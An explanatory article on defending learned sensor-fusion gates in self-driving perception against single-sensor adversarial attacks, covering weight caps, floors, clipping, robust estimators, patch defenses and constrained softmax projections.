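# Limiting how far any one input can sway a learned fusion model: weight bounds, Lipschitz gates and robust gate training

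## How does a learned gate divide trust among sensors, and how can one sensor take it over?

Sensor fusion combines the readings of several sensors into one estimate. A self-driving car, the usual example, uses a camera, a radar and a LiDAR (which sends out laser pulses and builds a cloud of 3D points from the returns) to detect things such as a pedestrian in the road. No single sensor is good enough alone. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on car perception, describes the trade-offs. Cameras are cheap and capture rich detail but do badly in low light. LiDAR measures depth precisely all round the car, but an attacker can spoof its signal and inject points where there is nothing. Radar works through fog and rain and measures speed, but has a coarser resolution than the other two.

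How much each sensor should count therefore changes with the light and the weather. Many learned fusion models handle this with a gate, a small network that takes in all the sensor streams and assigns each one a fusion weight for the current input. This lets the model rely less on a sensor that has stopped being useful. But an attacker who controls only the camera can largely control what the car detects if they can get the gate to give the camera nearly all the weight, even if the LiDAR and radar are working properly. The three main defenses are to bound the weights, limit how sharply they can change when the input changes, or train the gate on attacks. Each may make the model perform worse when a sensor breaks and the weights need to change quickly.

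### The gated sum

Each stream xᵢ first goes through its own encoder, a network that turns the raw reading into a list of features or into a prediction. Write vᵢ(xᵢ) for the encoder's output and wᵢ(x) for the weight that the gate assigns. The fused output is

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · vᵢ(xᵢ)

The encoder output vᵢ depends only on stream i, but the weight wᵢ depends on x, which contains all the streams. A change to the camera image can therefore alter the LiDAR's weight as well as the camera's own.

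Inside the gate, each stream gets a raw score sᵢ, which can be any number. Two functions commonly turn scores into weights. The softmax is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

and it makes the weights positive and forces them to add up to one. Streams then compete: the camera can gain weight only if LiDAR or radar loses it. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MMSense*, put a softmax gate over image, radar and LiDAR features in a system for wireless sensing. Their reason is the usual one, that radar does better in darkness and bad weather while LiDAR copes better when something blocks the view, so equal weights waste information.

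The sigmoid, wᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−sᵢ)), maps each score separately to a weight between 0 and 1. The weights don't have to sum to 1, so two healthy sensors can both have weights near 1. Designers can also apply the sigmoid to parts of a sensor's data. *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) computes a sigmoid weight for every location in the camera's feature map, so that a detector can reduce the influence of the area blocked by snow on the lens and keep the rest. By default, the system multiplies the features by 0.2 + 0.8R, where R is the estimated reliability, so even a location with zero reliability keeps a fifth of its strength.

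A stream's influence, meaning how far the output can move when that stream changes and the others stay fixed, depends on what the gate multiplies as well as on the stream's weight. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) sort fusion designs by stage: early fusion joins raw inputs or low-level features, mid-level fusion merges the features of separate encoders, and late fusion combines results near the output. The gated sum fits mid-level and late fusion. When the vᵢ are predictions, such as probabilities, f is a weighted average, and a stream with weight 0.1 can move it by at most 0.1 as long as the weights stay fixed. When the vᵢ are features, they may be large, and further layers process the sum, so a stream with a small weight can still move the final answer a long way.

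### Why designers added gates

The learned gate descends from the 1991 mixture of experts, in which a gating network weights the outputs of several specialised networks. Deep-learning versions for sensors appeared between about 2016 and 2018. In *Choosing Smartly*, Mees, Eitel and Burgard (2017) built one for a robot detecting people as it drove out of a dark building into a dim street. They trained one network on color images and another on depth images, froze both, and then trained a softmax gate to weight their predictions. In one dark frame, the gate gave the color network a weight of 0.38 and the depth network 0.62. Over the whole test sequence, the gated model scored 80.4 in average precision (a standard detection score, out of 100), against 71.1 for plain averaging and 72.0 for a fusion network without a gate.

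Arevalo, Montes-y-Gómez and colleagues (2017), in *Gated Multimodal Units for Information Fusion*, gated features instead, in a model that predicted a film's genre from its poster and plot summary. With two streams, they used a single sigmoid value z, multiplying one stream by z and the other by 1 − z. Another early design, NetGated, fused camera and LiDAR features to steer a robot. Shim, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning*, explain that NetGated was appealing because a weight of zero removes a failing sensor altogether, but they found the learned weights unstable in practice. Fusion without a gate can learn similar weighting, but only implicitly. The survey *Deep Multi-modal Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2019) draws this distinction, using the example of color images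 at night, which hold less information than LiDAR points.

Kim, Koh and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Deep Multi-modal Learning Based on Gated Information Fusion Network*, tested whether a learned gate helps when a sensor's data is damaged. They trained a camera and LiDAR car detector on inputs deliberately damaged by blanking, black boxes over objects, glare or random noise. When they blanked the camera, the average weight on its features fell close to 0 while the LiDAR's stayed close to 1. When they covered only part of the image, the weights dropped only there. With objects hidden in the camera image, the gated detector scored 88.1 on cars of moderate difficulty, and the same network with all weights fixed at one scored 78.5. The gate helped less when the camera was fully blank, with scores of 78.1 and 74.3, and a simple early-fusion network did slightly better than the gated detector,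 at 79.0.

The same behavior appears outside driving. *Uncertainty-Aware Crossmodal Fusion for Classification of Animal Behavior* (2026) describes a model that takes a barn recording both as a raw waveform and as a spectrogram. On clean audio, the two weights stay near 0.5. Adding noise to either input shifts weight to the other. These failures are benign because no attacker chose the corruption, and the gate should react strongly to them.

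### An attacker with one sensor

Now suppose somebody does choose it. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, define the single-source attack on stream i as

δ⁽ⁱ⁾ = arg max L( f(xᵢ + δ, x₋ᵢ), y ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct answer, L is the loss (a measure of how wrong the model is), and x₋ᵢ stands for the other streams, which stay clean. The attacker looks for the change δ, no larger than ε, that raises the loss the most. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary fusion models with three inputs fail under such attacks, even though two clean sensors might be expected to outvote one bad one.

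Nobody can solve that maximisation exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from the clean input or a random point near it. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the attacked stream, moves the stream a small distance in the direction that raises the loss, and, if the result is past the limit ε, moves it back to the nearest allowed point. Yang and colleagues used ten steps. The attack is adaptive because the gradient runs through the whole model, including the gate, so an attacker who knows the gate needs no separate method for fooling it.

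Adversarial training uses this procedure as a defense. At each training step, the engineer runs the attack against the current model, then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the attacked inputs, and usually on clean inputs too. According to Yang and colleagues, training the whole model this way takes a great deal of computing and lowers accuracy on clean data.

### Two routes to the output

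For example, a car's camera encoder might put the probability of a pedestrian ahead at 0.9, the LiDAR's at 0.9 and the radar's at 0.8. A softmax gate weights them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the fused probability is 0.88, and the car brakes above 0.5. An attacker then alters the camera image until its encoder outputs 0. If the weights stay the same, the fused probability falls to 0.52 and the car still brakes. But if the altered image also raises the camera's raw score in the gate by about 2.1, the weights become 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, the fused probability falls to 0.13, and the car doesn't brake.

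The algebra separates the two effects. Writing x′ for the input after the attack,

f(x′) − f(x) = wᵢ(x) · [vᵢ(xᵢ′) − vᵢ(xᵢ)] + Σⱼ [wⱼ(x′) − wⱼ(x)] · vⱼ(xⱼ′)

The first term is the content route, in which the attacker changes the stream's features or prediction and the old weight scales the damage. The second is the weight route, in which the attacker changes how much each stream counts. In the example, they contribute 0.36 and 0.39 to the fall. Either change alone would have done less harm, and extra weight on a camera that still gave the right answer would have done none.

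The content route is easier to observe. Without using gradients, Zhou and colleagues corrupted one sensor at a time in five camera-radar models, with blur, a distorting lens or false radar points. Heavy blur cut the average precision of CRN, an object detector, by about a quarter. Adding half as many false radar points as real ones lowered it by about 7 percent. The comparison is rough because the two corruptions are not matched in strength, but their explanation is plausible: these models rely on the camera, and they filter and down-weight radar before fusing it. A gate did not in itself protect a model, since the average error of the one model they describe as using a gated fusion module, a depth estimator, grew fivefold under the heaviest blur.

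The evidence for the weight route is more indirect. *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies cars that share features by radio, where a compromised car is the equivalent of a bad sensor. In the fusion scheme it examines, the receiving car multiplies its attention weights by a confidence map computed from the sender's own features. The paper argues that malicious features which match the pattern of high confidence can therefore draw large weights, and that small perturbations can have an outsized effect. *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests a PGD attack on one randomly chosen input of a classifier that estimates its own uncertainty. Accuracy fell, but so did the estimated uncertainty, to well below its level on clean data. A gate that relied on such an estimate would have no sign of the attack, and might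 well move weight towards the attacked stream.

### Attack and breakdown compared

Many gates rely on such estimates. *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data* (2023) lowers each stream's weight linearly as its estimated uncertainty rises, and its theory assumes that the estimate correlates with the stream's actual loss. This is often a fair assumption for fog, darkness or a blank image, because the corruption leaves marks that a gate can learn from damaged training examples. But an attacker searches for inputs on which the assumption fails.

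Benign failures can also break it. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) reports on classifiers that fuse text with tabular data. When the text stream failed on a Reddit task, weighting by confidence gave an error of 0.450, the same as fusion without that weighting, because the failed stream's confidence stayed high. Weighting by a separate estimate of competence reduced the error to 0.309. On a second dataset, even competence weighting did not help when the text stream failed.

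The data also do not always show which of the two cases has occurred. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, some of the blur imitates dust on a lens, and some imitates an attack that uses sound to disturb a camera's stabiliser. They also point out that a disagreement between camera and radar shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault.

If the camera in the pedestrian example simply fails, its encoder again outputs 0. A gate stuck at its clear-weather weights gives 0.52, as before. A gate that cuts the camera's weight to almost nothing leaves LiDAR and radar to share the rest two to one, and the fused probability recovers to 0.87. The attacker used this same responsiveness to lower the probability from 0.52 to 0.13. Letting weights fall freely but not rise doesn't work with a softmax gate, because weight taken from the camera has to go to another sensor, which the attacker may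 control. Making the gate less responsive weakens the attack but also reduces the model's ability to recover from a failed sensor.

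## What does a cap on a sensor's weight guarantee, and what does it leave open?

In the pedestrian example, the attack succeeded because the altered image raised the camera's weight from 0.4 to 0.85. A cap c, an upper limit on every stream's fusion weight, prevents this increase if c = 0.4. The most the attacker can then do is keep the camera at 0.4 and use the gate to shift weight from the LiDAR, which puts the probability of a pedestrian at 0.9, to the radar, which puts it at 0.8. The fused probability is then 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.50, and the car does not brake because it brakes only above 0.5. Lowering the cap to 0.39 raises the lowest fused probability the attacker can cause to 0.51, so the car brakes whatever the attacker does to the camera.

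This guarantee holds however much the attacker changes the image, because it already covers the worst possible camera output. It requires that the other sensors are clean and that every stream outputs class probabilities.

### With fixed weights

As long as the weights can't change, an attack on stream i can move the fused probability of any class by at most wᵢ.

What decides the answer is the margin, the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival. Write mⱼ for stream j's own margin, which lies between −1 (certain of the rival) and 1 (certain of the correct class). The fused margin is the weighted average M = Σⱼ wⱼmⱼ, and an attack on stream i can lower it by at most 2wᵢ. That gives a simple test for whether the answer survives:

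M > 2wᵢ

The test is stricter than it needs to be, since it treats the attacked stream as having been certain of the right answer beforehand. Using the other streams' actual margins gives a better one:

Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼmⱼ > wᵢ

In the pedestrian example, the three margins are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and the fused margin is 0.76. The simple test fails for the camera, because 0.76 is less than 0.8. The better test passes, because the LiDAR and radar contribute 0.44 and the camera can subtract only 0.40. The better test is right, because the car still brakes when the weights stay fixed.

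Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, derive the same pair of tests for a different problem. Their classifier, BagCert, scores many small regions of an image and adds up the scores. The attacker controls a patch that touches some of the regions. The simple test requires the total margin over all regions to exceed twice the number touched. The better test requires the total margin over the untouched regions to exceed the number touched. Certified accuracy is the share of images with a correct answer and a proof that no patch can change it. On the same model, the better test typically raised certified accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

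With more than two classes, the designer can run the test against each rival class separately. The designer can also safely use each stream's lead over its own nearest rival, but this rejects some inputs that the separate tests would pass.

### When the attacker can also move the gate

With a learned gate, the attacked stream also affects how the remaining weight is divided among the honest streams. The test therefore has to cover every set of weights that the cap permits:

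worst-case margin = min over w of [ Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼmⱼ − wᵢ ], where 0 ≤ wⱼ ≤ c and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

This is a small linear program, and a greedy rule solves it. The rule assigns the attacked stream as much weight as the cap allows, then fills up the honest streams in order of margin, smallest first, until the weights add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that greedy allocation is exact for the same kind of problem in language models, where softmax weights determine how much each word draws on the others.

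With three streams, a cap of 0.4 and honest margins of 0.9 and 0.6, the worst case gives the attacked stream a weight of 0.4, the weaker honest stream 0.4 and the stronger one the remaining 0.2. The worst-case margin is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.02, so the attack cannot change the answer. If the weaker stream's margin is 0.5 instead, the worst-case margin is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.4 = −0.02, and the guarantee fails. Without a cap, the attacked stream can take all the weight, and the worst-case margin is −1 however confident the honest streams are.

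A failed test doesn't prove that an attack exists. The calculation assumes that one altered image can both make the camera predict the wrong class with certainty and push the gate to the worst permitted weights. A real image may not be able to do both.

The designer runs the test once for each stream, because nobody knows in advance which sensor an attacker will choose. If all the tests pass on a live input, no change to a single stream would alter the model's answer. This is useful even when an attack is already under way, because the clean input differs from the live one in only one stream, so the model would have given the same answer without the attack. An attacker can still make the tests fail, and the car then needs some other way to respond.

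### Why the cap has to be below one half

In the defender's best case, every honest stream is certain of the right answer. The honest streams then contribute 1 − c and the attacked stream subtracts c, which leaves a margin of 1 − 2c. The margin is positive only if c is below 1/2.

Two streams can't satisfy that condition, because their weights must add up to 1 and so at least one is always 1/2 or more. Even with both weights fixed at exactly 1/2, a camera certain of one answer and a LiDAR certain of another produce a tie. A cap can therefore provide this guarantee only with three or more streams. For k streams, the cap has to lie between 1/k and 1/2. A cap of exactly 1/k forces all the weights to be equal, so the gate can't change them.

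The cap c must be below 1/2, but that alone is not sufficient. If the honest streams all have the same margin m, then m must exceed c/(1 − c), which is 0.50 for a cap of one third, 0.67 for 0.4 and 0.82 for 0.45. In poor visibility, honest sensors may well have smaller margins than these.

The argument also depends on the weights adding up to 1. With a sigmoid gate, an attacker might push the honest sensors' weights to zero, and a camera capped at 0.4 would then determine the output alone. The designer can prevent this by dividing the weights by their sum before applying the cap, or by adding a floor.

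### Caps and floors

A floor ε is a lower limit on every stream's weight. When the weights of k streams add up to 1, a floor also caps each weight at 1 − (k − 1)ε, because the other k − 1 streams each keep at least ε. With three streams, a floor of 0.3 implies a cap of 0.4, but a floor of 0.1 implies a cap of 0.8, which lets one stream outweigh the other two combined. The implied cap is below 1/2 only if the floor exceeds 1/(2(k − 1)), which is 0.25 for three streams.

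Capping each of three streams at 0.4 of the weight also gives each a floor of 0.2, because the other two can take at most 0.8. A floor of 0.3 implies the same cap but leaves the attacker less room to shift weight between the honest streams. In the example that failed, with honest margins of 0.9 and 0.5, the worst weights this floor permits are 0.4 for the attacked stream and 0.3 for each of the others. The worst-case margin is then 0.27 + 0.15 − 0.40 = 0.02, so the answer holds. The higher floor also makes the gate less flexible, since it has to leave a dead sensor 0.3 of the weight instead of 0.2.

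### Influence is weight times magnitude

All of this depends on probabilities not exceeding 1. A stream's influence is its weight times the magnitude of what it reports, and a cap limits only the weight. Suppose three sensors estimate the distance to a pedestrian who is 20 meters away. If one of them has a weight of 0.4, a false reading of 1,000 meters from it moves the fused estimate to 412 meters. If its weight is cut to 0.04, a false reading of 10,000 meters still moves the estimate to 419 meters.

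Logits, the raw class scores that a network produces before it turns them into probabilities, have the same problem. Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, write the fused margin as a weighted average of the streams' margins, as above, but in logits. Because logits have no upper limit, their guarantee needs an extra quantity for each stream, a Lipschitz constant τ, which is the largest ratio of the change in the margin to the change in the input. For two streams with logit margins ξ₁ and ξ₂, an attack has to be at least this large to change the answer:

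R ≥ (w₁ξ₁ + w₂ξ₂) / √( (w₁τ₁)² + (w₂τ₂)² )

This guarantee covers attacks only up to a certain size, while the guarantee for probabilities covers attacks of any size. The derivation also uses the same weights before and after the attack, so it doesn't account for an attacker who can change the weights the gate assigns.

Limiting a sensor's influence by capping its weight is even harder when the model fuses features. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020) point out in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* that a softmax-weighted sum can't leave the convex hull of the vectors it combines, the region that lies between them. But an attacker who controls one of the vectors can stretch that region as far as the vector can go, and later layers can amplify the change. In one mean-fusion model with three streams, each stream had a weight of one third, the tightest cap possible, yet a single-source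 attack reduced the model's accuracy at naming verbs to 0.3%.

Even probabilities are unsafe if the model multiplies them instead of averaging them, because a stream with very little weight can rule out any class by giving it a probability close enough to zero. A common version raises each stream's probability to the power of its weight before multiplying. Suppose the honest streams hold 0.9 of the weight and favor a pedestrian by nine to one, which gives odds of 9^0.9, or about 7.2 to 1. An attacked stream with a weight of 0.1 that puts the probability at 10⁻²⁰ multiplies those odds by 0.01, which makes them about 14 to 1 against.

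### Clipping what a stream reports

The remedy is to bound the content as well as the weight. In the multiplied version, keeping every probability between 0.01 and 0.99 keeps the odds no worse than about 4.6 to 1 in favor of a pedestrian. Converting logits to probabilities before averaging them has a similar effect. For features, the designer can shorten any vector longer than a limit B to length B. With fixed weights, an attack on sensor i then moves the fused vector by at most 2wᵢB. A guarantee about the final answer also requires a bound on how much the later layers can amplify that change.

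Clipping readings to a fixed range may still allow large errors, though. If the distance sensors can't report more than 200 meters, a false reading at that limit with a weight of 0.4 still moves the estimate from 20 meters to 92. Statisticians addressed this problem decades ago by clipping each reading's difference from the estimate instead of the reading itself.

Huber (1992), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a reprint of a paper from 1964, studied how to estimate the center of a set of measurements when most follow a normal distribution but a small fraction could come from anywhere. The estimators that came out best lie between the mean and the median. They find the value θ at which the clipped residuals cancel out:

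Σᵢ ψ(xᵢ − θ) = 0, where ψ(r) = r if |r| ≤ h, and ±h beyond that

With readings of 20, 21 and 1,000 meters and h = 1, the estimate is θ = 21. The residuals are −1, 0 and 979, and clipping the last one to h makes the sum zero. The mean would be 347. If the false reading were a million meters instead of 1,000, the estimate would still be 21.

The same estimator can be written as a weighted average in which a reading's weight is 1 when its residual r is within h, and h/|r| when the residual is larger. The false reading gets a weight of 1/979 relative to the others, and its weight times its residual stays at 1. The estimator works like a gate that gives a stream less weight the more it disagrees, and it keeps weight times residual bounded, which a cap on the weight doesn't do.

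Frank Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) treats this kind of sensitivity as a derivative. For an estimator T and a distribution F of the data, the influence of a single point x is

IF(x; T, F) = lim as t → 0 of [ T((1 − t)F + tδₓ) − T(F) ] / t

where δₓ puts all its mass at x. It measures how fast the estimate moves when a tiny fraction t of the data changes to x. If the influence has an upper limit over all x, statisticians call the estimator B-robust. For estimators of Huber's type, this comes down to whether ψ is bounded, as *Weak Moment Methods for Statistical Inference* (2026) explains. The plain mean has ψ(r) = r, which is unbounded.

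For regression where the input variables x can also contain outliers, *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) gives a condition that closely matches the fusion problem. It requires bounds on the slope of the loss and on the length of w(x)·x, the input multiplied by its weight, so an upper limit on w(x) alone isn't enough.

A similar one-half limit applies to the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025) note in *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* that the breakdown point can't exceed 1/2 for any location estimator where adding a constant to every reading adds the same constant to the estimate. An estimator with a bounded ψ reaches that limit when the unknown is a single number, but generally not when there are several unknowns. Fused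 features have many dimensions, so clipping each coordinate separately may protect less than the one-dimensional example suggests.

The median is the extreme case of Huber's approach. If two unattacked sensors give pedestrian probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, an attacked third sensor can't push the median below 0.8, but it can push the output of a gate with a cap of 0.4 down to 0.50. However, the median ignores the gate's information about conditions. If darkness and glare have disabled two of the three sensors, those two outvote the one that still works.

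### Clipped evidence in image classifiers

Defenses against adversarial patches apply these ideas to neural networks. The attacker changes a small area of an image as much as they like, for example with a sticker on a road sign, and leaves the rest unchanged. If a network averages evidence from many locations in the image, the patch affects it in the same way that one attacked stream affects a fusion model.

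Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, examined how such patches defeat ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. On ImageNette, a ten-class dataset, a patch covering 3% of the pixels raised the share of locations with a wrong prediction from 15.3% to 56.4%, and the final answer was wrong on 99.1% of the images. They give two causes. Each location in ResNet-50 draws on such a large area of the image that a small patch affects many locations, and the patch produces extremely large values that dominate the average. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, also found that patches usually produce feature vectors with very large norms, and their defense limits the norm.

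The two causes correspond to weight and magnitude, and a defense has to deal with both. BagNet, a modified ResNet, limits how many locations a patch can reach. In one version, each location draws on only 17 by 17 pixels. *DetectorGuard* (2021) applies the approach to object detection. It explains that a small area per location isn't enough without a secure way to combine the evidence, and it uses clipping for that.

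Clipped BagNet is the simplest complete example. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, the defense passes each location's logit u through tanh(0.05u − 1), which keeps the result between −1 and 1. At each corrupted location, the attacker can at most set the correct class to −1 and a rival to 1, so k corrupted locations create a gap of at most 2k. If the correct class leads by more than 2k across the untouched locations, no patch that corrupts k locations can change the answer. The 17-pixel version of BagNet has 26 × 26 = 676 locations. A patch that reaches a 6 by 6 block of them can create a gap of at most 72, while the other 640 locations can in principle build a lead of up to 1,280. Sensor fusion is much harder to protect, because an attacker with one of three equally weighted sensors controls 33% of the votes, compared with about 5% here.

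Clipping lowers accuracy on clean images. For the 17-pixel BagNet, Xiang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 95.9% on ImageNette without clipping, 92.3% when they limited the logits to between 0 and 15, and 87.9% with an upper limit of 5. ResNet-50 lost only 0.6 points at the tightest limit. They attribute the difference to BagNet recognizing the object at only a few locations, which need large values to outweigh the rest. A fusion model could have the same problem at night, when one sensor detects a pedestrian clearly and the others detect almost nothing.

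PatchGuard replaces clipping at the top with masking. For each class, it deletes the evidence in whichever block of locations has the most, using a block as large as the largest one a patch could corrupt. The mask removes false evidence if an attacker creates a lot of it, and a small amount isn't enough to change the answer. Against patches covering 3% of the pixels, PatchGuard certified 83.0% of ImageNette images, while Clipped BagNet certified 45.9% with almost the same clean accuracy. Part of the gain comes from a training method that Clipped BagNet doesn't use. Deleting one 6 by 6 block rarely changes the answer on a clean image, but with three sensors, the equivalent step would delete, for each class, all the evidence from the sensor that supports it most strongly.

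BagCert uses an extreme form of clipping that reduces each region's score for a class to 0 or 1. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, Metzen and Yatsura certified 60% of the images against patches of 5 by 5 pixels, about 2.4% of the image, with a clean accuracy of 86%. At that patch size, Xiang and colleagues report 57.7% for their best version of PatchGuard and 9.3% for Clipped BagNet.

### What counts as one stream

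A cap on each sensor's weight holds an attacker to that cap only if the attacker controls just one sensor. Metzen and Yatsura point out that a printed patch becomes part of the input of any system whose field of view includes it. A car with two forward cameras, a LiDAR and a radar might have a cap of 0.4 on each, but a poster that both cameras can see would control up to 0.8 of the weight. The cap has to apply to the two cameras together. If the car has only the two cameras and the LiDAR, the cameras count as one stream and the LiDAR as the other, and no cap can provide the guarantee with only two streams.

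BagCert's method suggests a rule for drawing these boundaries. For each possible patch, it counts every region whose score could change, whatever the network's parameters. A fusion designer could similarly list everything an attacker might alter in one action and group all the streams whose outputs depend on it. By this rule, the animal-behavior model that takes a barn recording as both a waveform and a spectrogram has only one stream, since anyone who plays a sound in the barn changes both. The rule also applies inside the network. If the LiDAR encoder uses camera features to select which regions to process, an altered image can change the LiDAR stream's output, so that stream no longer counts as honest.

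If the groups are unclear, the designer can assume that the attacker controls any two streams. Their combined weight must then stay below 1/2, so each cap must be below 1/4, which requires at least five streams. Patch defenses face a similar difficulty. PatchGuard's mask removes only one block for each class, and *DetectorGuard* notes that its protection is limited against an attacker who uses several patches.

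A car with a camera, a LiDAR and a radar would have the same problem with an object whose shape misleads the LiDAR and whose surface misleads the camera. If each sensor's weight were capped at 0.4, the two misled sensors could together hold 0.8 of the weight. To keep their combined weight below one half, the gate would always have to give the radar more than half, and the radar could then determine the answer alone.

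## How can a learned gate be made to obey a cap or a floor?

A softmax gate can put nearly all the weight on one stream, so a cap needs an extra step between the gate's scores and the fused output. Clipping any weight above the cap and then rescaling the weights to add up to 1 doesn't enforce the cap, because the rescaling can raise a clipped weight back above it. Suppose the gate assigns 0.7 to the camera, 0.2 to the LiDAR and 0.1 to the radar, and the cap is 0.5. Clipping gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8, and dividing by 0.8 raises the camera's weight to 0.625.

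The flaw is worst when the attack is strongest. If an attacker pushes the gate's weights to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), clipping the camera's weight to 0.5 and renormalising still leaves it at 0.5/0.52 ≈ 0.96. Without renormalising, the camera stays at 0.5, but the other two sensors total only 0.02, so the camera still dominates the output. The weight taken from the camera has to go to the other sensors, and the methods below differ mainly in how they divide it.

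| Method | Result for (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | Largest weight any input can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Clip at 0.5 and renormalise | 0.625, 0.250, 0.125 | 1 |
| Constrained softmax, cap 0.5 | 0.500, 0.333, 0.167 | 0.5 |
| Euclidean projection, cap 0.5 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.5 |
| Shifted sigmoids, cap 0.5 | 0.434, 0.325, 0.241 | just under 0.5 |
| Mixing with equal weights, floor 0.1 | 0.590, 0.240, 0.170 | 0.8 |
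| Mixing with equal weights, floor 0.25 | 0.425, 0.300, 0.275 | 0.5 |

A cap of 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simple, although a real one has to be lower.

### Sharing out the excess in proportion

Constrained softmax picks, from all the weights that obey the cap, the set closest to the gate's original output. It measures closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Malaviya, Ferreira and Martins (2018), in *Sparse and Constrained Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, define it as

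minimise Σⱼ wⱼ log(wⱼ / pⱼ), subject to Σⱼ wⱼ = 1 and 0 ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ

where pⱼ is the ordinary softmax weight and uⱼ is the cap for stream j. The solution has the form wⱼ = min(uⱼ, κpⱼ), where κ is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. Streams below their caps therefore keep their original proportions. A short loop finds the answer:

1. Compute the ordinary softmax weights.
2. Set every weight that exceeds its cap to the cap, and leave it there.
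3. Multiply the other weights by a common factor so that the total is 1.
4. If this pushes another weight over its cap, go back to step 2.

In the example, the camera drops to 0.5, and the LiDAR and radar share the other 0.5 two to one. Some outputs need a second round. With a cap of 0.4 and a gate output of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), the first round raises the LiDAR to 0.5, which is above the cap, so the LiDAR also drops to 0.4 and the radar gets the remaining 0.2. In the first example, repeating the faulty clip-and-renormalise step moves the camera towards 0.5, through 0.625, 0.571, 0.538 and so on, but the camera is still above the cap after any number of repeats.

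The caps have to add up to at least 1, or no valid weights exist. If each cap is 0.4 and one of a vehicle's three sensors goes offline, the other two can receive a total weight of only 0.8. Malaviya and colleagues had a similar problem in translation, where they limited the total attention each source word could receive, and solved it by adding a dummy word with no limit. A fusion designer could add a dummy stream that always gives every class the same probability. It would take the remaining 0.2 without favoring any answer, although the cap's guarantee still wouldn't hold with only two sensors.

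The same KL projection is also useful in training. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, train a model on several groups of data and give more weight to the groups where it does worst. One outlier group could take all the weight, so they cap each group's share, which amounts to minimising the average loss over the k worst groups instead of the loss on the single worst group.

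### Sharing out the excess equally

Another option is to measure closeness by ordinary straight-line distance. The permitted weights form a shape called the capped simplex, and the method projects the gate's output onto its nearest point. Wang and Lu (2015), in *Projection onto the capped simplex*, prove that the solution adds the same constant γ to every weight and then clips the results:

wⱼ = min(c, max(0, pⱼ + γ))

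Their algorithm sorts the weights and tries each way of splitting them into a group at 0, a group at the cap and a free group in between. For each split, the requirement that the weights add up to 1 determines γ:

γ = (1 − c · (number at the cap) − Σ pⱼ over the free group) / (number free)

A split is right when adding γ puts every weight in the range assumed for it. In the example, the camera is at the cap and the other two are free, so γ = (1 − 0.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.1, and the LiDAR and radar weights rise to 0.3 and 0.2. Three streams give at most ten splits to try.

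Both methods give the same guarantee, because it covers every set of weights under the cap, but they behave differently when a sensor is broken. Suppose the radar has failed and the gate has correctly reduced its weight to 0.01, with 0.79 on the camera and 0.20 on the LiDAR. Constrained softmax gives the radar 0.024, while the Euclidean projection gives it 0.155, because it splits the camera's excess equally between the LiDAR and the broken radar. This is a good reason to prefer constrained softmax for a sensor gate.

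Sparsemax applies the Euclidean projection to the gate's raw scores instead of its softmax weights, and it often sets weights to exactly zero. Given the scores that softmax turns into (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), sparsemax gives the camera all the weight. Malaviya and colleagues introduced constrained sparsemax, which adds a cap. With a cap of 0.5, it gives 0.5 to the camera, 0.5 to the LiDAR and nothing to the radar. In German-to-English translation, constrained sparsemax slightly improved the standard BLEU score, from 29.5 with softmax to 29.9, and reduced repeated words. Constrained softmax scored 29.4. But losing a working sensor matters more than getting one word of a translation wrong, and a designer who wants to keep every healthy sensor in use would have to add a floor.

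### Mixing with equal weights

The simplest way to impose a floor ε is to blend the gate's output with equal weights. For k streams,

wⱼ′ = (1 − kε) · wⱼ + ε

With three streams and a floor of 0.1, each weight is multiplied by 0.7 and then increased by 0.1. This takes one line of code, and the new weights always add up to 1.

Using the floor to impose a cap makes the gate much less responsive. A cap of 0.5 requires a floor of 0.25, and mixing then shrinks every change in the gate's output by three quarters. A cap of 0.4 requires a floor of 0.3, so each weight can only range from 0.3 to 0.4. Mixing also flattens outputs that already obey the cap, such as (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), which constrained softmax and the Euclidean projection leave unchanged. However, it guarantees a higher floor than they do for the same cap.

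### Gradients at the bound

Training adjusts the gate by following the gradient of the loss back through the weights to the scores. A cap interrupts this. For constrained sparsemax, Malaviya and colleagues derive

∂L/∂zⱼ = gⱼ − ḡ if 0 < wⱼ < uⱼ, and 0 otherwise

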